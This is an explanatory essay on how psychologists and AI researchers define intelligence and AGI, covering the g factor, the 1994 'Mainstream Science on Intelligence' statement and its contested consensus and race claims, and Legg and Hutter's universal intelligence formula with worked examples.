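# Definitions of intelligence and of AGI, and the use of the 1994 psychologists' statement in debates about AI

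## What psychologists and AI researchers mean by intelligence

Intelligence, in ordinary use, is the ability to reason well, learn fast or cope with unfamiliar problems. Psychologists have tested for it since Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first useful scale in France in 1905, but they have never agreed on what it is. AI researchers use the same word and also disagree about its meaning. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly an AI system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at human level or above. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be and how well the system must perform, so two researchers can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

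In 1994, 52 academics signed a statement about human intelligence that included a definition of it. AI researchers later used that definition to frame their tests of GPT-4, a large language model (a system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually gets further training to follow instructions and solve problems). Judging whether the definition can apply to AI first requires some psychology.

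### A century of expert definitions

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* printed the views of fourteen leading investigators under the title *Intelligence and Its Measurement*. Lewis Terman, who had adapted Binet's scale for American use, equated intelligence with abstract thinking. Edward Thorndike called it "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact". L. L. Thurstone saw it as closer to self-restraint, in which a person holds back an instinctive reaction, reworks it through imagined trial and error, and then acts on the improved version. Someone who calculates quickly and accurately would rate highly under Thorndike's definition, but not necessarily under Thurstone's.

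Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 with twenty-four experts. Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, report that sorting the answers took fifty-five categories and combinations of categories. Some contributors started from the nervous system and others from motivation, while Anne Anastasi placed intelligence in a person's behavior rather than in the person. The chapters in Sternberg (1986), *What Is Intelligence?*, include Lloyd Humphreys's "Describing the Elephant" and Earl Hunt's "The Heffalump of Intelligence". Urbina and Dillon think the definitions had become more sophisticated since 1921 and that the experts perhaps disagreed more.

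In *Can we define Intelligence?*, Haier, Flynn and Sternberg (2016) were still debating the question. Flynn recalled that the psychologist Arthur Jensen had rejected the concept of intelligence because there was no consensus on it and nobody could measure it directly. Flynn thought Jensen was wrong to reject it. Lubinski (2004) grants that verbal definitions usually lack consensus, but points to the one that the 52 experts agreed on.

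### What the tests test

The most famous way around the problem is to define intelligence by the tests, as Edwin Boring did in 1923 when he wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "intelligence is what the tests test". Terman (1921) had already warned against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass a particular scale. Later psychologists have criticized Boring's definition harshly, and Sternberg and Kaufman, in *Human Abilities*, call it empty and circular.

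Boring qualified the slogan in his article. He called the definition narrow, wished psychologists had picked a more technical word, and offered it as a starting point that further observation could extend. He also stressed how much it leaves out. The US Army's testing program in the First World War had found competent surgeons with low scores, and Boring saw no paradox in this, because they had the knowledge and skill the army needed and the test measured something else. With these qualifications, the definition accurately describes what a score is. The mistake is to drop them and treat the score as a measure of the whole mind.

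The intelligence quotient, or IQ, began as the ratio of tested "mental age" to actual age, multiplied by 100. An eight-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old had an IQ of 10/8 × 100, or 125. The ratio doesn't work for adults, because performance on the tests levels off in the teens (at about fourteen, on Boring's figures) while age keeps increasing. Modern tests instead compare each person with others of the same age. Test makers set the average at 100 and usually set the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. On that scale, a score of 115 is higher than about 84 percent of scores in the comparison population, and 130 is higher than about 98 percent.

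An IQ is a rank on a convenient scale. Someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70, and an IQ of zero would not mean having no intelligence. If everybody improved by the same amount and the test's publisher recalculated the averages, nobody's IQ would change. The journalist Walter Lippmann wrote in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922) that the numbers made it easy to mistake an intelligence test for something like a ruler. An IQ computed for an AI system shows where a person with the same answers would rank among people. It takes a further argument to conclude from that rank how intelligent the system is.

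### The general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in 1904 and proposed that a single general factor, later called *g*, contributes to all mental functions, while specific factors affect only particular tasks. He pioneered factor analysis, now a family of statistical methods that summarize the correlations among many test scores using a few underlying variables.

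A small example shows what the summary amounts to. Give a vocabulary test, an arithmetic test and a test of puzzles with shapes to a large group of people. Rescale the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes 3 units of variance in all. Suppose every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shapes |
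|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first principal component is the weighted combination of the tests that captures as much of the variance as possible. The tests are interchangeable here, so each gets the same weight. The plain sum of the three scores has a variance of 6, the total of all nine numbers in the table. The squared weights must add up to 1, so each weight is 1/√3, which divides that variance by 3. The first component therefore has a variance of 2 out of a total of 3, or two thirds.

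The figure of two thirds overstates how much the three tests have in common. Even if the tests were uncorrelated, the first component would account for one third of the variance, because the three components would have equal shares. The figure also depends on the number of tests, and falls to 55 percent with ten tests that all correlate at 0.5. A principal component also includes some of the variance specific to each test. Factor analysis in the strict sense separates the shared variance from the specific variance, and for the three tests it puts the shared part at half.

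This pattern doesn't show that people have a single general ability, because unrelated skills could also produce it. Suppose people had only three such skills, all of equal weight (memory, speed and visualizing). If vocabulary drew on memory and speed, shapes on speed and visualizing, and arithmetic on memory and visualizing, any two tests would share exactly one of their two skills and so correlate at 0.5. The table would be identical to the one above, and the first component would still account for two thirds of the variance, even though no skill enters all three tests. Other explanations would also fit. For instance, learning to read well might make arithmetic problems easier to learn.

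Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, summarize the general objection that factor analysis can show that a common cause could explain the correlations but cannot on its own rule out the alternatives. They also describe a modest way to keep *g*, as shorthand for the fact that the scores correlate, without claiming why they do.

Psychologists working with similar data have described the structure of intelligence quite differently. Thurstone's later work repeatedly found seven "primary mental abilities", among them verbal comprehension, spatial visualization and general reasoning. Philip Vernon preferred a hierarchy, with *g* at the top, broader and narrower groups of abilities in between, and specific skills such as changing a tire at the bottom. Thorndike had said in 1921 that assuming a general power behind every intellectual task contradicted what was known.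 But he accepted that abilities were correlated, and wrote that a boy at the fifth percentile on the tests would rarely be above average in any large area of mental activity. This suggests that *g* can be useful for prediction even if no single underlying ability turns out to exist.

### Construct validity

Thorndike judged a test score by what it could predict. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old boy with ordinary American schooling, whose score would predict his book-learning rather accurately, his thinking about machines, crops or merchandise less accurately, and his handling of other people perhaps less accurately still. Psychologists now discuss this kind of question as construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Prediction is part of the evidence for construct validity, and that evidence comes from human test-takers.

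Boring argued that a rat's performance in a maze reflects some special ability and does not count as a test of intelligence in his sense until correlations show that it belongs with the other tests. The same reasoning applies when software takes a test designed for people. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes this point about the bar exam and the SAT, a US college admissions test. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do many other things, but a machine's score alone does not show whether it has flexible ability or is reproducing material from its training data.

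Human tests can mislead in a second way, which gets less attention. Intelligence tests are built to separate people from one another, so they skip whatever nearly everyone can do. Terman, whose contribution was printed right after Thorndike's, remarked that people of very low intelligence could see, hear, balance a bicycle or steer an automobile about as well as a genius. He concluded that the important intellectual differences lay elsewhere, which is reasonable for people but a poor guide to machines. What humans find easy is often hard for computers and vice versa, an observation known since 1988 as Moravec's paradox. A test battery designed for humans can therefore miss the weaknesses that set a machine apart.

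### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud worried about arms races between states with fully automated factories and armies. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. He cared about whether these systems could replace people, not whether they were conscious or resembled a brain.

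The phrase did not catch on at the time, and the people who later popularized it arrived at it independently. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), Ben Goertzel recalled that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously". The main alternative, "strong AI", implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. The book, *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), gave the field its name. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use of the phrase only some years later.

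The term "artificial general intelligence" was meant to contrast with "narrow AI", meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialized area such as chess or medical diagnosis. Mitchell describes the new term as an attempt to return to the field's original goal after projects like the chess computer Deep Blue had drawn attention away from it. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took the contrast as disparaging everyone else's research, and she notes that many of the supposedly narrow projects later helped advance machine intelligence.

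Goertzel counted the echo of *g* among the strengths of the name "artificial general intelligence". The borrowing is slightly odd, because *g* summarizes differences among people, while AGI is supposed to be a property of a single system. He also acknowledged that no real-world intelligence is totally general. In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel go further and say that even human intelligence is "not all that general", since so much of it is specialized for things like vision and social life. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists at all, natural or artificial. She argues that abilities can conflict, and that young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but for related reasons are bad at long-term planning.

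Pennachin and Goertzel did not try to impose a definition on their contributors, but asked only that each be clear about which one they were using.

### Four kinds of definition

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some seventy definitions, sorted by source. The psychologists' definitions tend to mention mental abilities or adaptation to the environment. Ten of the eighteen definitions from AI researchers mention goals or ends, compared with a handful of the thirty-five from psychologists. Legg and Hutter thought that many of the definitions said the same thing in different words, and that success at goals already implies abilities such as learning and understanding. Someone who thinks it matters how a result comes about can reject the second claim.

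In the debates about AGI, four kinds of definition do most of the work:

- Lists of abilities, such as reasoning, planning and learning. The 1994 definition belongs here.
- Success at goals across many different environments, whatever goes on inside the system.
- Efficiency of learning, which gives credit for picking up new skills from little experience and not for skills already in place. An early relative is the psychologist Herbert Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity".
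- Performance at work. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind GPT-4, describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Choosing a definition of intelligence or AGI is partly a value judgment. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that calling something "intelligent" both describes and praises it, so every definition reflects a view about which abilities are worth having. OpenAI's definition of AGI, for example, leaves out work that has no market price.

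Researchers who define intelligence differently can also reach opposite verdicts on the same system. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent with unlimited computing power. Pennachin and Goertzel judge intelligence by the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, and they rank AIXI among the most intelligent programs in their book. Pei Wang, another contributor, defines intelligence as the ability to work and adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. By his definition AIXI is not intelligent, because it never has to limit its computation.

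## How the 1994 statement was written, signed and disputed

In the fall of 1994 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray published *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence and social class in the United States. *Intelligence: New Findings and Theoretical Developments* (Nisbett, Aronson and colleagues, 2012) lists the book's main arguments: IQ tests measure intelligence accurately, scores predict success at school and at work, IQ is highly heritable and hard to change, and genes probably explain at least part of the differences in average score between racial groups. The book sold more than 300,000 copies and started a bitter public dispute.

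Nisbett and colleagues describe the press coverage of *The Bell Curve* as largely uncritical. But Linda Gottfredson, a professor of education at the University of Delaware, thought that most of the coverage was rubbish, and that reviewers were dismissing as pseudoscience ideas that intelligence researchers broadly accepted. She wrote the 1994 statement in reply.

### Two weeks in 1994

Gottfredson first offered the *Wall Street Journal* an essay. David Brooks, the paper's editorial features editor, turned it down but said he would consider a short statement of what experts regarded as mainstream if 10 to 15 of them signed it and it reached him within two weeks. This history comes from Gottfredson (1994), *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, as reprinted with her notes in the journal *Intelligence* in 1997.

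She wrote a draft in a few days, choosing claims to counter what she took to be the most common errors in reviews, opinion pieces and broadcasts. She faxed it to half a dozen leaders in the field, including the editor of *Intelligence*, and asked them to correct it. Several nonexperts told her whether they could follow it. Meanwhile she compiled a list of academics to invite, drawing on the fellows of relevant divisions of the American Psychological Association (APA), the editorial board of *Intelligence*, the contents pages of books and journals on the subject, and suggestions from colleagues. She left out researchers who worked outside universities because their employers often restrict what they can say in public.

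Early the next week, Gottfredson and an assistant began faxing the statement to the invitees, with a deadline of five o'clock that Friday. They could sign or decline, but they could not change the text. She did not tell them who else was on the list or who had already signed, and only one person asked. In an interview with Wainer and Robinson (2009), *Linda S. Gottfredson*, she recalled that the newspaper could not edit the text either. The newspaper printed the statement on December 13.

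The 1994 definition is therefore Gottfredson's own wording. About six colleagues checked it, and 52 people signed the statement that contained it. About two thirds of the signers phoned or wrote to her, mostly with praise, though some sent wording they preferred. Gottfredson later acknowledged that many signers would have written the statement somewhat differently.

### The definition and the tests

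The first of the 25 claims defines intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves, "among other things", reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas, learning quickly, and learning from experience. Gottfredson added that intelligence is more than book learning or skill at taking tests, and described it informally as "catching on" or "figuring out" what to do.

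The definition has no scale and no rule for combining the seven abilities. It also does not settle whether something that reasons well but cannot learn from experience has intelligence. Psychologists had little need to settle this, because nearly everyone they test has all seven abilities to some degree, and they study the differences between people.

The second claim is that tests measure intelligence "so defined", and measure it well. The words "so defined" commit the signers to the view that the tests capture what is in the definition, including learning from experience and figuring out what to do. Robert Sternberg had argued that tests measure mainly analytic ability. A typical test item is a problem that someone else has formulated, with all the information supplied and a single right answer, whereas practical problems are usually vague and incomplete.

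Some evidence supported Sternberg. Brazilian street children could do the arithmetic that their trading required although they had failed mathematics at school. Skilled bettors on harness races implicitly weighed as many as seven variables at once, and their ability to do so was unrelated to their intelligence test scores. But these people had a lot of practice at one thing, so the findings don't show that tests miss practical problem solving in general. Three of the signers, Arthur Jensen, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, had already published criticisms of Sternberg's related work on business managers.

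In *Human intelligence differences*, Deary (2001) avoids the difficulty by using "intelligence" only for the differences among people that mental tests measure, and acknowledges that the tests do not cover every human capability. The evidence supports the signers' second claim much better under Deary's narrower definition than under the one the signers gave one paragraph earlier.

The other claims about measurement are that all intelligence tests measure the same intelligence, whether they use words or shapes; that scores follow a bell curve; that the tests are not biased against black Americans or other native-born English speakers; and that the brain processes involved are still little understood.

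### Life outcomes and heredity

Five of the statement's claims concern the practical importance of IQ. The signers held that IQ is probably more strongly related to important educational, occupational, economic and social outcomes than any other single measurable trait. They said a high IQ is more of an advantage in complex work and least of one in routine jobs. They also said that a high score does not guarantee success, and that personality, special talents and experience matter too and are sometimes essential, but across a narrower range of tasks.

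Five more of the statement's points deal with why individuals differ. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a particular population that is associated with genetic differences. The signers put the heritability of IQ between 0.4 and 0.8, and inferred from most estimates that genes matter more than environment. They also wrote that IQ changes little after childhood and that nobody yet knew how to raise low IQs permanently.

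Nisbett and colleagues give the same range for heritability, 0.4 to 0.8, but object to treating it as a fixed property of intelligence, because it depends on how much people's genes and environments vary in the population under study. In one American study of twins, the environment siblings share accounted for almost all the variation in IQ among the poorest families and genes for almost none, while the reverse was true among the best-off families. Later attempts to replicate this finding have had mixed results, especially in Europe. Nisbett and colleagues also report that IQ rises by 12 to 18 points when working-class children are adopted into middle-class homes. Schools could not run adoption as a program, but a gain that large suggests the signers were too pessimistic about the effect of environment.

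The last of the 25 claims is that the research neither dictates nor rules out any social policy.

### The claims about race

Eight of the claims concern racial and ethnic groups. The signers wrote that the IQ scores of white Americans center on about 100 and those of black Americans on about 85, with Hispanic Americans in between and Jews and East Asians somewhat above the white average. They saw no persuasive evidence that the gaps were closing. They wrote that there was no definitive explanation for the gaps, that most experts thought environment was important, and that "genetics could be involved too".

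Mainstream scientists now regard the genetic explanation of these gaps as discredited. In November 1994, a few weeks before the statement appeared, the APA set up a task force to report on the issues that *The Bell Curve* raised. Its report, *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns* (Neisser et al., 1996), concluded that nobody knew what caused the gap between black and white Americans and that there was no direct support for a genetic cause. One study had tested children whom American soldiers fathered with German women during the postwar occupation. Average scores did not differ between those with black fathers and those with white fathers, though there is some dispute about possible confounds. Other studies had estimated the African ancestry of black Americans from blood groups and found no significant correlation with IQ.

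The high heritability of IQ need not make a genetic cause of the gap more likely, although some people had argued that it did. The task force used an example from the biologist Richard Lewontin to show why. In his example, a farmer sows seed from one genetically mixed stock in two fields, fertilizes one and withholds key nutrients from the other. If conditions are uniform within each field, the differences among plants in the same field are genetic, so heritability within each field is 100 percent. The difference between the two fields, however, comes entirely from the soil.

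The signers accepted this logic, writing that it is wrong to assume that whatever makes individuals differ also makes groups differ. So the dispute is about whether the lives of black and white Americans differ enough for the fields to be a good comparison. The task force thought science could not answer this, but noted that average scores in many countries had risen by more than 15 points in fifty years, too fast for genetic change. Environmental differences can therefore produce a gap at least as large as the one between black and white Americans.

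Later work also casts doubt on some of the descriptive claims about groups. In 1995 the task force thought the gap between black and white Americans might be narrowing but wanted larger studies. Nisbett and colleagues reported in 2012 that it had shrunk by 0.33 standard deviations, or about 5 IQ points. The task force also cited more than a dozen American studies in which children of Chinese and Japanese descent averaged about 97 or 98, slightly below the white average. Estimates for Japan itself ranged from no real difference to an average of 111.

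The task force did agree with the signers on two points. It put the long-standing test-score gap between black and white Americans at about 15 points. It also found that black students did not do better at school or college than their scores predicted, so in that sense the tests were not biased. But it noted another sense of "bias", in which low scores are one more result of a society that disadvantages black Americans almost everywhere.

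### What counts as a consensus

Gottfredson sent 131 invitations and received 100 replies by the deadline. Fifty-two people signed and 48 declined. Of those who declined, 7 thought the statement did not represent the mainstream, 11 did not know whether it did, and 30 had other reasons. She lists the remaining 31 people as not located before the deadline. The Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights organization, says in its hostile profile *Linda Gottfredson* that these 31 ignored the letter, but her figures do not show that they saw it.

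How strong the agreement looks depends on who goes into the denominator:

| People counted | Number | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone invited | 131 | 40% |
| Everyone who replied | 100 | 52% |
| Everyone who replied, except those who did not know | 89 | 58% |
| Only those who signed or said it was not mainstream | 59 | 88% |

The figure of 88 percent is too generous, because it leaves out the 30 people with other reasons, some of whom disagreed with the content. Gottfredson also sorted the refusals by the reasons people gave in their own words. Eleven people disagreed with the statement's content or with calling it mainstream. Sixteen gave reasons that had little to do with whether it was true. Some disliked the statement's lack of qualifications or its publication in a newspaper, and others feared for their jobs or funding or did not want to appear next to certain other signers.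 Gottfredson thought these sixteen seemed to agree with the content. Adding them to the signers gives 68 people in favor and 11 against, or 86 percent, but this relies on her reading of their comments and leaves out the ten people who gave no explanation.

These percentages don't measure opinion in the field as a whole, because the list was not a random sample of researchers. Gottfredson warned that "no inferences can be drawn" about who declined, since many worthy scholars were missing only because she had overlooked them or failed to reach them that week. These gaps also make it hard to infer from the 52 names what most researchers thought. "Consensus" is too strong a word for the result, because although a majority of those who replied endorsed the statement, a sizable minority did not, for a mixture of scientific and other reasons.

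The figures are even weaker evidence of support for the definition, because nobody voted on it separately and a signature covered all 25 claims. Four of those who declined to sign disputed the concept of general intelligence itself, and one comment was that "it is not a useful concept". Jensen signed, although Flynn recalled that Jensen rejected the concept of intelligence.

When *Intelligence* reprinted the statement in 1997, signers writing in the same volume described intelligence in different ways. Gottfredson called it the ability to deal with complexity. Robert Plomin, writing with Stephen Petrill, equated it with *g*, the general factor behind test scores. John Carroll, who had reanalyzed more than 400 sets of test data, reviewed the definitions in the literature and found no agreement. Evidently, the signers accepted the 1994 definition as a reasonable description for newspaper readers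 but did not feel bound to use it in their own work.

### Objections to the signers

Donald Campbell, a former president of the APA, was among those who declined to sign. He drafted a letter to the *Wall Street Journal* about the statement, which appeared in a 1996 article after his death. He counted only ten measurement experts among the 52 signers. He also named two others who had refused, Sternberg and Lee Cronbach. Cronbach's refusal is striking because Gottfredson's reading list for the statement includes his textbook on psychological testing. He had also written the classic 1955 paper on construct validity with Paul Meehl, who did sign.

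Gottfredson had described the signers as experts in intelligence "and allied fields", and she had invited geneticists, anthropologists and specialists in hiring, so having only ten measurement experts is less damning than it sounds. The small number matters more for the claims about what the tests measure and whether they are biased, because those claims call for expertise in measurement. The signers also included Garrett Hardin, an ecologist whom the Southern Poverty Law Center gives as an example of a signer with no relevant qualifications.

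Campbell also objected to the content. He thought the order of the claims suggested that the gap between black and white Americans had a genetic cause, whether or not Gottfredson intended it to. He also thought the claim about test bias ignored unequal opportunities in education. Gordon Harrington objected in 1997 that the signers treated validity as a property of the tests themselves, when it depends on how and where people use them. Melanie Mitchell later made the same point about giving the bar exam to software.

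Critics also object to the signers' funding. According to the Southern Poverty Law Center, at least 20 of the 52 signers received grants from the Pioneer Fund, a foundation created in 1937 to promote "race betterment". One signer, R. Travis Osborne, was a director of the fund, and two others, J. Philippe Rushton and Richard Lynn, later became its presidents. Gottfredson had also received grants from the fund. She told Wainer and Robinson that she had been unable to get funding elsewhere, that she and her husband, the sociologist Robert Gordon, had spent months investigating the charges against the fund, and that none of them held up. Her university blocked the grants in 1990, and an arbitrator ruled the following year that the university had violated her academic freedom, but the ruling did not clear the fund.

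The Pioneer Fund grants make it harder to treat the 52 signatures as 52 independent opinions, though they don't make the researchers' findings false. The fund supported Thomas Bouchard's study of identical twins raised apart, for example, before other funders would. Some signers also had ties to Herrnstein and Murray's *The Bell Curve*. According to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Pioneer Fund*, many of the researchers cited in the book had received grants from the fund, including the signers Jensen, Lynn, Osborne and Hans Eysenck. Two other signers, Gottfredson and Gordon, had met a skeptical Murray at a conference in 1986 and persuaded him over dinner that IQ tests were valid and not biased against black people. So the statement in part restated conclusions that some of its signers had helped put into the book.

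Deary, who is no opponent of intelligence testing, called the *Wall Street Journal* "an odd place for such a document". He thought that readers might see the signers as one-sided, because they were largely committed to the kind of research they were endorsing. (He also calls the statement a full-page advertisement, which does not fit Gottfredson's account of submitting it to an editor.)

Gottfredson argued that the statement contained only basic findings that any specialist would recognize, and that researchers needed to speak together because newspapers rarely printed their individual letters. She recalled that it met with "deafening public silence" but circulated widely, and gave academics something short to point to when people called their views fringe. Plomin, asked in 2015 whether he regretted signing, said that it had distracted him from his research but that the basic facts were right.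 He called some of Herrnstein and Murray's interpretations of them "quite bizarre". Lubinski (2025), another signer, still holds that no field in the behavioral sciences is more effective in practice, or more maligned, than the measurement of human abilities.

### The APA's more cautious report

The APA's task force, chaired by Ulric Neisser of Emory University, worked very differently. Three APA bodies each nominated one of its eleven members, and the others were chosen after long consultation to cover a wide range of views. The group met twice in early 1995, revised its drafts repeatedly and settled disputes by discussion. All eleven members endorsed the final text, including three signers of the 1994 statement (Bouchard, John Loehlin and Robert Perloff) and Sternberg, who had refused to sign it.

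Neisser and colleagues began with the observation that people differ in their ability to understand complex ideas, adapt to the environment, learn from experience, reason, and overcome obstacles by thinking. Most of these abilities resemble items on Gottfredson's list, with adaptation as the main addition. They noted that the differences are never entirely consistent, because the same person does better on some occasions and in some domains than in others. They treated concepts of intelligence as attempts to organize these facts, and wrote that none of the concepts "commands universal assent". In the 1994 definition, by contrast, a single general capability underlies all the listed abilities.

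The two groups also described similar evidence in different tones. The signers called the relation between IQ and performance in education "very strong". The task force put the correlation between test scores and school grades at about 0.50 and said that the scores predict achievement "moderately well". Squaring that correlation shows that 25 percent of the variation in grades is associated with differences in scores, which is a lot for a single test but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The task force ended with a list of unanswered questions and wrote that the confident tone of most of the debate was "clearly out of place".

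Gottfredson saw the report as confirming her statement. She wrote that it differed in purpose, emphasis and "degree of equivocation" but also concluded that differences in intelligence exist, that tests can measure them fairly, that they are partly genetic within racial groups, and that they affect people's lives. She was right about those four points, but the task force did not accept that the tests cover intelligence as a whole. It named creativity, wisdom, practical sense and social sensitivity as forms of intelligence that standardized tests do not sample, whereas the signers had treated creativity as separate from intelligence.

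The 1994 definition nevertheless outlasted much of this argument. Nisbett and colleagues wrote their 2012 review to update the task force's report, gave the environment a larger role than the report had, and reported a narrowing racial gap. Yet they took Gottfredson's definition as their working definition, omitting only the words "a very general mental capability" before the list of seven abilities. The omission fits their view that at least two dimensions, the ability to solve new problems and the store of knowledge a person has built up, describe IQ better than one. It let them use the list without claiming that a single capability lies behind it. That claim of generality later attracted AI researchers to the definition.

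## Legg and Hutter's formula for machine intelligence

AI researchers quoted the 1994 definition long before anyone tested a language model against it. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) gave it as one of six definitions of human intelligence, crediting "L. S. Gottfredson and 52 expert signatories", though Gottfredson was one of the 52. A year later they listed it in their collection of some 70 definitions as a "common statement with 52 expert signatories". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they took the signatures as proof that the definition was fairly mainstream.

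Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. A ranking like IQ was unsuitable because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude. The tests themselves were also unsuitable, since simple programs could score about as well as a person on them. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) recounts that Sanghi and Dowe wrote such programs in 2003.

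### What became of the seven abilities

Legg and Hutter looked for what the psychologists' definitions had in common. Most described an individual dealing with an environment and succeeding or failing at some goal. Many also stressed learning, which implies that the individual doesn't fully know the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

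Legg and Hutter left the seven abilities in the 1994 definition out of that sentence because they considered them implicit in success at goals. They treated intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and allowed that a machine might get the same effect from capacities people don't have. The 1994 definition leaves open how to judge a system that reasons well but cannot learn from experience. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, such a system gets credit for whatever it achieves and loses credit wherever success depends on learning.

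The disadvantage is that an agent's inner workings don't affect its measured intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter answered that if such a machine succeeded across a huge range of environments, they would not care how it did so. They also wrote that their definition did not conflict with the 1994 one, but here it does, at least on an ordinary reading, because the 1994 definition names reasoning and planning, and a lookup table does neither.

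For similar reasons, they left computing resources out of their measure. They argued that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. The measure does reflect how quickly an agent learns from experience, which François Chollet later made central to a rival definition.

Legg and Hutter used the psychologists' definitions more to justify their measure than to derive it. They acknowledge that the measure grew out of a ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to match the equations for AIXI, his agent with unlimited computing power, so AIXI ranks highest by design. Their argument didn't depend on the 1994 definition either. In 2006 they drew their one-sentence definition of intelligence from six definitions, including the 1994 one. In 2007 they drew the same sentence from ten others, and only then discussed the 1994 definition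 as compatible with it.

### The formula

The setup comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins each round, and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count can notice and switch to zero or two. Nobody has to explain the goal to the agent, so the setup also works for animals and for programs that don't understand language.

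An agent's score, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is a sum over environments:

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)**

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
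- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long string of random digits almost always has high complexity, because no short program will print it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the sum. Each extra bit of description halves it.

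The limit on total reward deals with a problem in comparing fast and slow learners. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another averages 0.2 for 80 rounds of exploration and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the slower one leads by 936 to about 900. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but then the winner depends on the rate chosen. With a limit on the total, each environment has its own balance between early and late rewards.

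The formula weights environments because a sum that counted infinitely many of them equally would not be meaningful. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although the expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. The formula's weights likewise reward agents that expect simple patterns.

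It also means that an agent's score drops a lot if it fails at trivial tasks, which human tests leave out. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on the formula, because chess carries little weight and Deep Blue scores almost nothing elsewhere. A crude program that just remembers which action has brought the best rewards after each observation would score higher.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, with descriptions of 1, 2 and 3 bits (realistic descriptions would be far longer). A specialist gets the full reward in A and nothing in B or C. A generalist gets half the reward in each.

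| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score | | | 0.5 | 0.4375 |

The specialist scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the generalist scores 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 0.4375. The specialist scores higher even though it is useless in two of the three environments.

A different programming language could describe the same environments using 3 bits for A and 1 for C. The specialist's score would then fall to 0.125, while the generalist's would stay at 0.4375. This would reverse their ranking, although neither agent would behave any differently.

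### The choice of programming language

Every programming language makes some things shorter to describe than others. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give the example of Lisp, which is built around lists and would put more weight on environments that involve them. Prolog, which is built around logical rules, would favor environments with a logical structure.

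Legg and Hutter had a partial defense. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another through a translator, so switching languages adds at most the translator's length to K. This addition usually matters little in complexity theory, but it matters more in the formula because each bit changes a weight by a factor of two. In the example above, A's description grew by 2 bits and its weight fell to a quarter. A 100-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of up to about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change, but expected the choice between simple languages to make little difference for highly intelligent machines.

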